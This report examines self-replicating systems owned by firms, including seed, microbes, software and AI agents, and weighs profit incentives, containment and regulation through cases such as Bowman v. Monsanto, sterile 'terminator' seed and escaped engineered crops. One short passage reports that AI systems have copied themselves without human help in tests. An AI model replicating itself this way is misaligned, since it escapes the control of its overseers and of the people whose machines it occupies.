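# Self-replicating systems owned by companies, and whether governments should limit their reproduction

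## What is a self-replicating system, and who can own one?

A self-replicating system carries out the steps needed to make a working copy of itself, given suitable surroundings. Wheat, yeast and computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine over a network) do this, and some AI systems have done it in tests. Several of these are products. A seed company, for example, sells something that can keep multiplying after the sale, on land the company does not control. If there are too many copies, or copies in the wrong place, they can harm people who never bought anything. This raises the questions of whether the public can trust such a company to limit the number and spread of copies, and what a government could do if it can't.

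### Copying and replication

Replication means that the system itself makes the copy. Three different events can turn one copy of a program into two. A person may copy the file into another folder, which isn't replication because the file does nothing. A program may duplicate itself when a user gives the command. This is replication, but a person decides when it happens. Or a system may find a machine with free space, get access to it, copy its own files there and start the copy running, all without a request from anyone. The last two cases are less distinct than they seem, since one command can set off any number of copies.

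*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a system reproduces itself only if it makes its copy independently of everything else. This excludes file copying, because the operating system does part of the work. Taken literally, it would also exclude wheat, which needs soil and rain. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin (2020) concede that nothing is truly self-reproducing, because a structure and its surroundings always produce the copy together. Their definition therefore covers machines that can copy themselves "within a defined range of environments".

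The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called what a replicator's surroundings supply the *Rahmen*, or frame. It could include raw materials, energy, ready-made parts and information. According to Taylor and Dorin's later chapter, *More Recent Developments*, Zuse judged a replicator's autonomy by how complex a frame it required. This idea is useful to anyone who wants to control a population of replicators, because somebody might be able to withhold each item in the frame.

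Replicators can also be divided into "trivial" and "non-trivial" classes. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) classes crystals and computer viruses as trivial because they rely on their environment to do the copying, and reserves "non-trivial" for systems that carry instructions as complex as themselves. The distinction is important for explaining how life began, but much less important to a regulator. The Internet worm that Robert Morris wrote in 1988 caused widespread damage even though its logic was not sophisticated.

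### From Butler to Moore

In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English sheep farmer Samuel Butler. He wrote that machines still depended on people for "the continuance of their species", but might yet acquire reproductive organs, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction". Butler already saw a commercial motive for making machines that reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* discusses at length, people devote their labour to making machines "breed better and better". Taylor has since added an earlier figure to the history, John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor and utopian of the 1830s and 1840s. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself, with small accidental differences, so that the ones best at finding fuel would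 last longest. The subject stayed speculative until the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out its logic. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* describes several working models built within the next decade. On a computer in Princeton in 1953, Nils Aall Barricelli ran numbers that copied themselves and mutated. The geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks which, when he shook them in a channel, hooked together in pairs only if one linked pair was already among them. Homer Jacobson, a chemist, did much the same with model railway cars.

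The business case dates from the same decade. In *Artificial Living Plants*, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore (1956) proposed machines that would sit on the seashore, draw raw materials from air, water and sand, and use sunlight to build more of themselves. People would harvest them like sugar cane, perhaps for their magnesium. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this the first known suggestion for a real-world use of physical replicators. Moore judged a design by how long its population took to double. Six months or a year would make the machines very successful, while a machine that multiplied no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment. He advised against harvesting gold because the machines would soon produce so much that it would lose its scarcity value. He also saw that a population left alone would "fill up the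 oceans and the continents", so he wanted the machines to copy themselves exactly, "lest [they] take on undesirable characteristics", and perhaps to migrate like lemmings to a harvesting site. He thought international controls on where they could grow were clearly necessary. He guessed that development would take five to ten years and cost $50 million to $75 million if the chemistry went well.

### Von Neumann's scheme

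Moore could treat the logic of the problem as solved because of von Neumann's 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which Arthur Burks later edited for publication in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The lectures begin with the puzzle that organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, while machines seem bound to produce simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it plus rules for building it.

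Von Neumann described a self-replicating system with four components, surrounded by an unlimited supply of loose parts. A constructor builds any machine for which it has a description, using up the description as it works. A copier takes one description and produces two. A controller switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order. The fourth component is the description, a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. None of these can reproduce alone, but together they can if the tape describes the other three. The controller first starts the copier, which produces two tapes. It then starts the constructor, which uses up one tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases them together.

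Burks notes that if the copier makes only two tapes, the parent cannot replicate again, because one tape is used up in building the offspring and the other leaves with it. The number of machines able to replicate stays at one. If the copier makes three tapes, the parent keeps one, and the number rises to two.

The machine uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without regard to its content. Because the tape is copied directly, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on without end. Cells do the same thing, translating genes into proteins by one mechanism and duplicating DNA by another (Rocha, 2025, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*). Von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

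The tape's double use, as instructions to follow and as data to copy, also explains inheritance. A change to the tape passes to offspring because the constructor builds from the altered version and the copier duplicates it. Damage to a machine's body may stop it from copying, but offspring don't inherit the damage because it isn't on the tape. If a change falls in the part of the tape that describes the copying machinery, the offspring usually cannot reproduce. Von Neumann therefore considered a further device, D, that the system builds along with its copy. A change to the description of D leaves the copying intact, and every later generation builds the altered D.

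In a commercial system, D would be whatever the customer pays for, such as insect resistance in a crop. Errors in D would therefore be a problem, because they affect the product and are readily copied.

An evolvable system is a replicating system whose copies vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them. Von Neumann wanted this property, and used heritable mutation to distinguish real self-reproduction from the growth of crystals. Moore wanted to avoid it, because selection can move a population away from what its designer intended. Usage varies in the field. The 2024 review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* reserves "self-replication" for exact copies. A wider sense that includes inexact copies is better for questions of control, because an inexact copy that works still adds to the population.

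### How fast copies multiply, and when they die out

If a population doubles at regular intervals, its size after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start and d is the doubling time. Take an invented case, a single copy that doubles daily. After 20 days there are about a million copies, and after 30 days there are 1,073,741,824. Half of that billion appeared on the last day. Moore ran the same sum in years and got his billion machines after 30 of them. The practical trouble is how little warning there is. An owner who first notices the population at one per cent of the largest tolerable number has fewer than seven doublings left, which in the invented case is less than a week.

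The formula describes growth at a constant rate but does not show what it would take to reverse that growth. That depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed. Each generation is R times the size of the one before, so a population that starts with N0 copies has N0 × R^g in the generation g generations later. To use invented numbers again, a population that starts with 1,000 copies has about 117,000 after 50 generations if R is 1.1, but only about five if R is 0.9, and it soon dies out. In the second case, about 10,000 copies ever exist, including the first 1,000. A population with R below 1 goes extinct because its generations shrink towards zero and their sum is finite.

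R measures growth per generation, so the speed of growth also depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation lasts T and R is above 1, the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R. At an R of 1.1, the population doubles roughly every seven generations, which is about seven hours if a generation lasts an hour and about seven years if it lasts a year.

An owner therefore only has to keep the average below 1, not prevent every unwanted copy. But R depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Von Neumann made the general point that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying its environment. The same seed may have an R below 1 on a dry roadside and well above 1 in an irrigated field next door, and the field alone is enough to sustain the population.

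Growth always stops eventually. Von Neumann's machine can build only while there are loose parts to pick up. Energy was the harder limit for Moore, who noted that the energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it catches rises only with its area. His plants therefore had to be small or very thin, and they had to move so that they didn't fatally shade one another. Software is limited by memory and processor time. People also remove copies by harvesting, weeding or deleting them. Removal is the only one of these limits that can work early, because shortages set in only after the copies have taken up most of the land, light or computing power, which other people may have wanted.

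### What exists and what is for sale

Firms sell living products in large quantities, mainly seed but also yeasts and engineered microbes. Living products are the only kind of self-replicating system with a long commercial record.

Self-replicating software also exists, but most of it is not sold. Viruses and worms have circulated since the 1970s without the consent of the people whose machines they use. Researchers keep more controlled kinds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, small programs competed for the memory and processor time they needed to copy themselves, and occasionally made copying errors. *More Recent Developments* describes how parasites soon evolved that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' copying code. Commercial software, by contrast, normally spreads because a person copies or installs it.

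Firms sell AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. Whether agents count as replicating depends on how much of the system has to be copied, and by whom. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes agents that start "siblings" to divide up a task as an early form of replication, although these siblings normally run on equipment that someone has already provided. Evidence of fuller replication comes from tests. For example, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems completed the whole replication process.

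Physical machines are the least advanced. Demonstration models exist, and a cybernetics organisation called Artorga made and sold Penrose's simplest blocks to schools and universities. Later robots can assemble copies of themselves, but only in very particular surroundings. Machines that would gather their own raw materials, such as Moore's plants or self-replicating factories, remain proposals. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin placed most of this hardware at the concept and prototype stage. They expected significant progress to take several decades, but thought it prudent to assume that some laboratory or company would eventually succeed, because the first to do so might earn a great deal.

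### What an owner owns

Two parties can own a self-replicating product at once. The customer may own a particular copy, such as a bag of seed, while the firm holds rights in the design through a patent, copyright, a trade secret or the contract of sale. In this report, "owner" by itself means the firm that holds such rights and earns money from the system.

Within limits, these rights let the owner forbid others to make, use or sell copies, charge for permission, and sue anyone who proceeds without it. They can be enforced only against people and don't give the owner control over the copies themselves. A court can order a farmer to stop planting, but it can't stop a weed or a computer worm from spreading by issuing an order to it. Keeping copies within the place, number and use allowed by the owner or the law is called containment, and it requires physical or technical means, such as a fence,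 a sterile variety or a server that refuses the connection.

For ordinary goods, the difference hardly matters. A toaster company doesn't know where its toasters are, but it knows that no more exist than left its factory. Moore contrasted a factory, which makes goods at a constant rate, with his self-replicating plants, whose output would grow exponentially. Once a firm sells such a plant, the customer can make more of them, and the firm can no longer tell from its sales how many exist.

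A firm can have legal rights over a system without physically controlling it, even if the system does not replicate itself. One example is an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The firm may keep its copyright and attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's computers and may not know who has them. If a self-replicating system's description changes and its descendants inherit the change, a court might also have to decide whether the firm's rights still cover them. The firm would have an obvious reason to claim ownership of a valuable descendant and deny ownership of one that has done damage.

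## Does profit lead a firm to limit copying or to encourage it?

A firm that profits from a self-replicating product tries to stop its customers from copying it, while making as many copies as it can itself. The firm loses money on the copies customers make for themselves and earns money on those it sells, runs or rents out. Neither incentive depends on whether copying harms outsiders, though limiting customers' copying can also protect them.

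### When customers can become competitors

Lim (2013) points out in *Self-Replicating Technologies and the Challenge for the Patent and Antitrust Laws* that every buyer of a self-replicating product can become a rival seller, so the owner may make only one sale. One soybean seed grows into a plant with dozens of beans, so a farmer who replants the harvest could have plenty of seed to sell within a few seasons.

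The American company Monsanto used patents and contracts to limit copying of its seed. Its Roundup Ready soybeans carry a gene that lets them survive glyphosate, a common weedkiller, and by 2013, according to Lim, 93 per cent of American soybean farmers used the technology. Buyers signed an agreement to plant the seed for one season only and to save none of the harvest for replanting. ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), released when the campaign group was called RAFI, reported that Monsanto had enforced these terms with private investigators and legal action against more than 100 growers. Lim puts Monsanto's total winnings from farmers at more than $23 million.

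Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, found a way around the agreement. The facts come from the US Supreme Court's opinion, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. Bowman bought Roundup Ready seed for his first crop each year and kept to the terms. He thought his late-season crop was too risky to justify the premium price, so he bought soybeans meant for food or animal feed from a grain elevator, a business that stores and resells harvests. Most local farmers grew Roundup Ready, so he expected many of them to carry the gene. He planted the beans and sprayed the field with glyphosate, which killed the plants that lacked the gene. He saved seed from the survivors for the next year, and harvested eight crops this way. Monsanto sued, and a district court awarded it $84,456.

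In *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), Bowman relied on patent exhaustion, the doctrine that an authorised sale ends the patent holder's control over the item sold. He argued that farmers normally use seed by planting it, so Monsanto was asking for a special exception for self-replicating products. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that exhaustion covers only the particular item sold. Bowman could eat his beans, resell them or feed them to animals, but he could not use them to grow more without permission. Otherwise, the patent would protect Monsanto for only one sale instead of the 20 years the law provides.

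Bowman also argued that the soybeans had copied themselves, since beans sprout unless someone stores them carefully. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense". In her view, Bowman had controlled the reproduction, because he had chosen when to plant, killed the plants that lacked the gene and saved the rest. The Court limited its ruling to cases like his. It left open two situations that seem closer to software than to soybeans, one where a product replicates outside the buyer's control and one where copying is a necessary but incidental step in using it, as when a computer copies a program to run it.

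The ruling stopped customers from running "farm-factories" in competition with Monsanto, as the patent scholar Kevin Collins put it in Washington University in St. Louis' *Supreme Court decision closes loophole in Monsanto's business model*. It did nothing to reduce the number of Roundup Ready plants, and Monsanto didn't want it to, since the company earned more when farmers planted more. An owner with this motive looks for copies that replace a sale, and has little commercial reason to remove a plant that grows from seed spilled beside a road, because that plant doesn't replace one.

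### Seed that would grow only once

A biological barrier to replanting saved seed protects a seed company even in countries that don't enforce its patents. Hybrid maize had long offered a partial barrier, because seed saved from a hybrid crop does not breed true, but wheat, rice, cotton and soybeans had nothing similar. In March 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a joint patent on a method of making a crop's seed sterile.

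The method, which Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues (1998), in *Control of plant gene expression*, describe, adds three pieces of DNA to the plant:

- The first contains a gene that kills the seed and a promoter, or switch, that works only late in the seed's development. A blocking sequence between them keeps the gene off.
- The second contains a gene for an enzyme that can cut out the blocking sequence.
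- The third produces a repressor, a molecule that stops the plant from making the enzyme.

Untreated plants produce fertile seed, so the company can multiply its own stock. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical, such as the antibiotic tetracycline, that disables the repressor. The enzyme then cuts out the blocking sequence. The farmer's seed still grows normally, because the promoter is inactive at that stage. When the new crop's own seeds mature, the promoter switches on the lethal gene, and those seeds cannot germinate. If this worked in every seed, R for the farmer's crop would be zero.

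Oliver and colleagues wrote that the method could keep a crop from reseeding by accident or spreading beyond the field, but its backers talked mostly about money. The president of Delta and Pine Land told RAFI that he expected its largest effects "in markets or countries where patent laws are weak or non-existent". A Department of Agriculture spokesman said the goal was to make seed owned by American companies more valuable and to open new markets in poorer countries.

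RAFI replied that up to 1.4 billion poor farmers relied on seed they had saved or exchanged with neighbours. Activists called the method "terminator" technology. They explained it to the public by comparing it with hybrid seed, according to *Breeding confusion*, a history of hybrids. Critics directed much of their anger at Monsanto, which had announced plans to merge with Delta and Pine Land. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large funder of crop research for poor countries, took his concerns to Monsanto's board. *Genetically Modified Crops* quotes the foundation's advice to disavow terminator systems. The foundation also wanted seed companies in developing countries to rely on plant variety protection, a weaker right than a patent.

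In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, gave way and committed the company not to sell sterile-seed technology (*Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, 1999). Monsanto gave up little at the time, because it did not yet own the method, which was at least five years from the market and might never have worked commercially. Shapiro also left open the option of a different approach, which would keep the seed fertile but switch off the engineered trait in the next generation. Campaigners objected to that too, and *Terminator Terminated?* (ETC Group, 1999) attacked Monsanto for continuing to work on such methods.

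Governments took up the matter in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that the United States has never ratified. Their decision, reproduced in the Convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*, recommends that members approve no field tests until scientific data can justify them, and no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments have shown the technology to be safe and beneficial. People usually call this a moratorium, though ETC Group (2000) complained that it fell short of a ban. The decision also asked members to study whether the technology might help limit gene flow, the movement of genes from a crop into other plants.

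In 2006 Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland wanted to let governments assess each product separately. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006) records that Malaysia, speaking for a large group of developing countries, opposed this because of the threat to seed saving. An industry representative answered that farmers could save the seed that many of these technologies produced. The meeting ended with a decision to keep the moratorium and reject case-by-case assessment.

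No company ever sold the seed. *Transgene Bioconfinement*, a 2023 review, attributes this partly to public opposition over seed saving, but considers the approach promising for containment. *Transgene Biocontainment Strategies for Molecular Farming* describes other obstacles: the system is expensive, depends on treating the crop with an outside input, and makes the crop harder to propagate.

Still, opponents objected mainly to who would benefit. The method would have kept engineered crops from spreading, as many critics of those crops wanted, but only by making farmers return to the company every year. The seller controlled the chemical switch and could go on breeding from its own stock. Opponents had good reason to see the method as a way to control farmers, because its backers had promoted it as one. As a result, the public lost a possible method of containment. People might have accepted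 a similar method more readily if a public body had controlled the switch, or if the company had used it only on plants that nobody replants.

### Copies the owner runs itself

The incentive changes when the owner keeps the copies and sells what they produce. In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin say self-replicating machines are commercially attractive because their output grows exponentially from a fixed initial cost. A firm in this position wants more copies as long as each new one will earn more than it costs to run. Moore advised against harvesting gold because extra copies would stop being profitable.

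An example with invented numbers shows where the firm's stopping point differs from the best one for everybody. Suppose the nth copy earns the firm

100 − n/10 dollars

after running costs. The first copy earns $99.90, the 500th earns $50 and the 1,000th earns nothing, so the firm stops at 1,000. Now suppose that each copy also imposes an expected $40 of harm on outsiders. This is an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers and is missing from the firm's accounts. A copy is worth having only if it earns at least $40, and the 600th is the last that does.

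| Copies | Firm's earnings | Expected harm to outsiders | Earnings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $41,970 | $24,000 | $17,970 |
| 1,000 | $49,950 | $40,000 | $9,950 |

The last 400 copies bring the firm about $8,000 and cost other people $16,000. The firm makes them anyway, without any malice or carelessness, because it receives the $8,000 and doesn't pay the $16,000. The best number isn't zero either, since the first 600 copies do more good than harm. (The sum leaves out anything customers gain beyond the price they pay, which would raise the best number.)

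The $40 could come from a small chance of a large loss. Suppose each copy has a probability of 0.001 of escaping, independently of the others, and each escape does $40,000 of damage. The chance of at least one escape among N copies is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

which is 63 per cent at 1,000 copies and 45 per cent at 600. Cutting the number of copies by 40 per cent therefore removes less than a third of the risk. To bring the chance below 5 per cent by limiting numbers alone, the firm could keep only 51 copies.

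Better containment would do more. If the firm cut each copy's chance of escape to a tenth of its current level, it could run all 1,000 copies with less than a 10 per cent chance of any escape. Expected harm would fall from $40 a copy to $4, so the improvement would be worth up to $36 a copy. A firm that doesn't pay for the damage has no financial reason to spend anything on it.

The example treats every escape as a separate accident, which may be wrong for something that replicates. If R is above 1 outside the firm's premises, the first escape may found a population that does all the damage, and a second escape adds little. If the loss is $40,000 however many copies escape, the best number of copies rises to about 820, because each further copy adds less to the chance of a loss. If the loss is $400,000, the best number is zero, but the firm chooses 1,000 in both cases.

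### What rivals do to restraint

Now suppose two firms share this market, and the nth copy still earns 100 − n/10 dollars whichever firm runs it. One firm knows that 600 copies is the best total, so it stops at its half share of 300. The other sees that the 601st copy would still earn about $40, so it keeps copying until it has 700, which brings the total to 1,000 again. Outsiders face the same harm as before, and the firm that held back has given up about $4,000.

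The same thing happens with spending on safety. If better containment costs $20 a copy, a firm that buys it has to charge more than a rival that doesn't, or accept a lower profit. Customers who can't see the difference will buy the cheaper product.

A firm loses more by delaying when its product replicates. A toaster manufacturer that stops for three months to test its product loses three months of sales. But if two firms start with equal stocks of a replicating product, the stocks double every month (again an invented figure), and one firm pauses for three months, it restarts with an eighth of its rival's stock and stays at an eighth for as long as both keep doubling.

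A single dominant owner can more easily limit copying, and has a selfish reason to do so, since extra copies lower the price of everything it already sells. When there are many sellers, each ignores most of that loss because it falls on the others. Breaking up a dominant owner could therefore increase the number of copies and the harm they do. Lim, however, wants more competition in seed and other self-replicating technologies, and describes a US Justice Department report that attributed high prices and shrinking choice to mergers. High prices and poor containment are both reasonable concerns, and a government may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

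Competition can also lead firms to restrict copying by others. Melvin Oliver, the main inventor of the sterile-seed method, told RAFI that he wanted to protect American technology and keep the country's agriculture competitive with foreign producers. This competition encouraged a biological limit on customers' copies but gave no firm a reason to sell less seed.

### What might hold a firm back

Reputation can restrain a firm, as Monsanto's pledge shows. In July 1999, according to a press account archived by IATP, an American farm-policy institute, the company still had no intention of giving up the technology. It did so within three months. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, writes that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering and that it risked frightening off possible foreign partners. But reputation makes a firm respond to whatever the public objects to,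 which here was a containment method. *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment* (2024) suggests that the old controversy, along with uncertainty about how American regulators would treat containment, may still make companies wary of building it into their organisms.

In principle, insurers could do better. If an insurer charged the firm $40 a copy, the expected harm in the example, the firm would stop at 600 copies. A discount for good containment would give it a reason to pay for that too. This works only if the firm would otherwise have to pay for the damage, since it has no reason to insure against losses that fall on others. The insurer also needs some basis for its estimate of 0.001, and a new kind of replicator has no record of losses. One escape could also produce claims from thousands of people at once, a risk that insurers often exclude.

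Some customers will demand control over copying to protect themselves. A bank that rents AI agents doesn't want stray copies running on its computers, and a brewer doesn't want a supplier's yeast in the wrong tank. But these demands cover the customers' own premises and little of what happens to other people. Many soybean farmers wanted to copy their seed freely, because replanting saved them money.

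### What is specific to profit

Owners and inventors without a profit motive also release replicators. Robert Morris earned nothing from releasing the Internet worm of 1988. The Department of Agriculture, a public body, helped invent sterile seed and promoted it in much the same terms as its commercial partner. The external-cost argument applies to all of them, since a hobbyist or a ministry can also overlook harm to strangers, so a rule that covered only companies would miss some of the danger.

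Profit encourages copying because a firm earns money from every copy it sells or runs, and can spend that money on making the product copy faster or run in more places. A hobbyist may be satisfied when a program has copied itself once, and a research team needs only enough copies for its experiment. If a firm's managers decide that they have made enough, investors can replace them, or a competitor can take the business. However, a firm has records, assets and an address, which the author of an anonymous worm may not, so a court can find the firm and make it pay for damage, unless it is too small to cover the full amount.

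## What happened when firms sold living things that reproduce?

A court can make a firm pay only after the harm is done. Since the 1970s, regulators of engineered crops and microbes have tried to act before harm occurs, with mixed results. Governments have regulated these organisms for longer than any other commercial replicators.

### From laboratory rules to product rules

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, issued guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. Laboratories had to match their precautions to the danger of the experiment. Physical precautions, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, made an escape less likely. Riskier experiments also required a biological precaution, bacteria so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going outside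 the laboratory. Such bacteria keep R below 1 even if they escape.

The NIH could enforce these rules only through its grants. A university that broke them might lose its federal money, but the rules did not bind companies that paid for their own research, even though those companies had the strongest commercial reason to make large numbers of copies. Companies generally complied by choice, partly because they feared that Congress would pass something stricter, and in 1980 the NIH gave them a formal way to submit their plans.

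In *The Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, Breyer and Zeckhauser (1975) doubted that binding rules would work. They argued that the benefits of genetic research would look tangible and its harms speculative, so political pressure would override an agency's restrictions. They noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had controlled atomic research through its monopoly over radioactive material, and thought a monopoly over human eggs would be harder to achieve. They preferred review panels and the opinion of colleagues. Their example was the heart transplant, which surgeons rushed to perform after the first success and many hospitals then voluntarily suspended. Suspending the operations was enough to stop the transplants, but a grass may keep spreading after a firm stops planting it.

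By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. The White House science office responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework, which divided the field among three agencies under existing laws. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes how this works for plants. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) controls field trials of crops that might be plant pests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those a plant makes itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encourages developers to consult it about food safety before they sell a crop. After its trials, a firm can ask USDA to deregulate the crop, which normally ends the department's control over where it grows and how much of it there is.

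This arrangement left gaps because Congress had written the laws for other purposes. USDA's rules covered an engineered crop only if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most developers had, since a common tool for inserting genes was a bacterium that causes plant disease. GAO found in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) that newer methods could produce crops with no plant-pest DNA, and that USDA had no authority over those crops. USDA replaced the rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the replacement in 2024.

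Engineered microbes for industrial uses came under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on chemicals. The EPA decided that a microbe counts as a chemical substance, and that it is new if it combines genetic material from different genera (groups of related species), regardless of how well it reproduces outside a tank. Under the agency's 1997 rules, a company must normally notify it 90 days before making a new microbe commercially and 60 days before testing one outdoors, with exemptions for some familiar microbes in closed tanks. In *Reproduction-Powered Industry*, Parent (2014) called such oversight insufficient, partly because microbes, unlike ordinary chemicals, "constantly change their forms and functions without warning".

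### StarLink maize

StarLink was a maize that Aventis CropScience had engineered to kill insects and survive a weedkiller. The USDA deregulated it in 1998, but the EPA approved it only for animal feed. Rawson (2001) explained to Congress that its insecticidal protein resisted heat and digestion, and so might cause allergies. The restriction could work only if farmers, hauliers and grain elevators kept StarLink apart from other yellow maize, and they had no system for doing so.

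In September 2000 a laboratory in Iowa found DNA from StarLink maize in shop-bought taco shells, which it had tested for the campaign group Genetically Engineered Food Alert. The University of Hawaii's agriculture college notes that growers and processors had mixed StarLink with other maize while following standard practice. Pollen had also carried the gene into neighbouring fields.

StarLink made up less than half a per cent of American maize, by Rawson's figures. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that licensed farmers had grown about 50 million bushels in 2000 and that neighbouring fields had produced another 20 million. Yet an Aventis executive estimated that 430 million bushels in storage contained some StarLink, mostly from the 1999 harvest. Mixing explains most of the difference, because one truckload of StarLink tipped into a full grain bin makes the whole bin unsellable as food.

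Food companies recalled more than 300 products. According to GAO, maize sales to Japan fell by more than 20 per cent and exports to South Korea by more than 70 per cent, although large harvests in Argentina and Brazil caused part of the decline. Nobody knows the total loss, and estimates differ widely. One group of economists put the producers' lost revenue at $26 million to $288 million. Another study found that StarLink lowered the maize price by 6.8 per cent for a year, which would be roughly $1 billion on an annual crop worth about $15 billion.

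Aventis agreed to reimburse the government for buying up the 2000 StarLink crop, according to an EPA announcement, but it did not cover every cost. When maize prices fell, the government had to make larger support payments to farmers, which GAO's sources estimated at $172 million to $776 million. Farmers in three states sued the company for lost exports and lower prices. *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides* said that Aventis had clearly failed in its duty to keep StarLink in animal feed. It added that the agency had no evidence of any allergic reaction and thought the risk extremely low.

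The clean-up worked. USDA tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the protein. Maize rarely survives for long unless people sow it, so R fell below 1 once farmers stopped planting StarLink. The EPA also stopped approving crops for feed alone and began requiring developers of insecticidal crops to supply a quick test for the modified gene.

### LL601 rice

Bayer CropScience had permission to grow LL601, a rice it had engineered to tolerate a weedkiller, only in regulated trials, and never sold it. In July 2006 the company told USDA that the gene had turned up in Cheniere, an ordinary long-grain rice. Both varieties had grown at a research facility affiliated with Louisiana State University between 1999 and 2001. Investigators could not establish whether someone had mixed the seed there or the plants had cross-pollinated. Either way, growers had unknowingly multiplied the engineered rice along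 with the ordinary one.

A few months later Arkansas officials reported engineered material in a second conventional rice, Clearfield 131, which belonged to Bayer's rival BASF. The material came from another Bayer variety, LL604. USDA stopped the distribution and planting of Clearfield 131, which may have cost BASF millions of dollars in lost sales.

The FDA saw no danger to health, and in November 2006 USDA deregulated LL601 because it closely resembled a rice the department had already approved. That ended the legal problem in the United States but did not satisfy foreign buyers. Japan banned American long-grain rice. The European Union demanded tests and turned many shipments away, which closed a market that had taken up to 10 per cent of exports. Greenpeace's *GM Contamination Register 2007* lists 41 cases of contamination by Bayer's engineered rice. GAO quotes an estimate of $741 million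 to $1.285 billion for the worldwide cost, which deserves some caution because it comes from an environmental group.

USDA investigated for more than a year and fined nobody, because it could not prove how the rice had escaped. The growers sued, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle with about 11,000 of them. They were able to recover money because they had clear financial losses and the gene could be traced to its owner.

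### Creeping bentgrass

Scotts, an American lawn-care company, worked with Monsanto on a creeping bentgrass that survives the herbicide glyphosate, so that golf courses could spray weeds without killing the turf. Unlike maize, this grass lives for years, spreads by runners as well as seed, and crosses with wild relatives. While the USDA still regulated the grass, Scotts planted large seed fields in Jefferson County, Oregon, and in Idaho. *Gene Escape from Glyphosate-Resistant Creeping Bentgrass Fields* (Zapiola, Mallory-Smith and colleagues, 2006) describes a control area of 4,500 hectares.

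In August 2003 two windstorms blew seed beyond that area. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* reports that pollen fertilised ordinary bentgrass up to 13 miles away. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist at Oregon State University, told the magazine that she had warned USDA beforehand. She thought permitting the seed fields amounted to deregulating the grass, because its biology practically guaranteed that it would spread even without a storm. A 2005 audit found that USDA did not track the locations of field trials or review companies' containment plans.

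In 2010 farmers in Malheur County discovered the grass, which nobody had planted there, when Roundup failed to kill it. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, reports that it grows in irrigation canals and crosses with other plants, so people trying to remove it might not recognise it. Scotts surveyed the area and sprayed what it found. The company counted 424 plants in Malheur County and 441 in Jefferson County in one later spring, according to the Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*. These figures are minimums, since a survey misses some plants.

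USDA investigated Scotts for violations at trial sites across the country, including missing records, inadequate borders and plantings larger than its permits allowed. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $500,000, the legal maximum, and to run three compliance workshops. Scotts also spent millions of dollars trying to eradicate its engineered grass but failed, as Newsweek's *Getting Bent Over Bentgrass* (2017) reported. Non-GMO Report's *GM grass invades Oregon*, from a newsletter critical of engineered crops, says a 2015 deal with USDA freed the company from funding the clean-up as long as it did not market the grass. USDA deregulated the grass in January 2017. The Center for Biological Diversity protested in *USDA Grants Final Approval for Invasive GE Grass* (2017) that the grass was still spreading unchecked.

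OPB calls the grass more of an annoyance than an ecological disaster. But with R apparently above 1 along the canals, neither a fine nor the company's spending could reverse the release, and local farmers still have the weed. The Malheur outbreak also raises a problem for any system of penalties, because USDA had already imposed its maximum fine three years before anyone found the grass there.

### Refuges against resistance

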